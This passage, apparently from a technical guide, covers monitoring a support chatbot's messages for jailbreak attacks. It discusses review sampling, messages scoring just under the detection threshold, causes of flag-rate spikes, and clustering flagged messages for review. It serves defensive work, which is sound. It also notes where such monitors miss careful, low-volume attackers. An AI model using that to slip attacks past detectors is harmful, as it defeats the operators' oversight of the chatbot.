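Random sampling takes a lot of review work when attacks are rare. One per cent of the support chatbot's unflagged messages is about 2,000 a day, which would double the reviewers' work. If the detector misses four attacks a day, each day's sample has a 4% chance of including any of them. Sampling would reveal a large campaign, but not a few careful attackers. Checking a larger share of the messages just below the threshold can help, since some attacks score there, as SAA did with MTK. Those messages then need a smaller weight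 in the estimate.

When the flag rate jumps, an operator can start looking for the cause by checking which segments are affected. If the rate rises in every segment on the day of a new prompt template or model version, the change probably caused it, and the operator should reset the threshold. If it rises in only one segment, there may be a new group of customers or an attack campaign. The operator can't tell which from the scores alone, but usually can by reading examples. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, half of the new harmless items fell into at most three clusters, so a reviewer could have explained thousands of flags by reading a few dozen items, much as LeakSealer's reviewers do.

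The reviewer should read messages from the edge of a cluster as well as its centre, because one cluster can hold both harmless and harmful messages. It also helps to check how many accounts sent the messages and whether they share unusual wording. Copies of a jailbreak will probably share whole sentences, whereas sixty customers reporting a power cut will describe it in different ways.

If the cluster is harmless, its messages can go into the calibration data, and into the reference data at the next refit. If it is an attack, the operator should keep its messages out of both and save some to test the next version of the detector.
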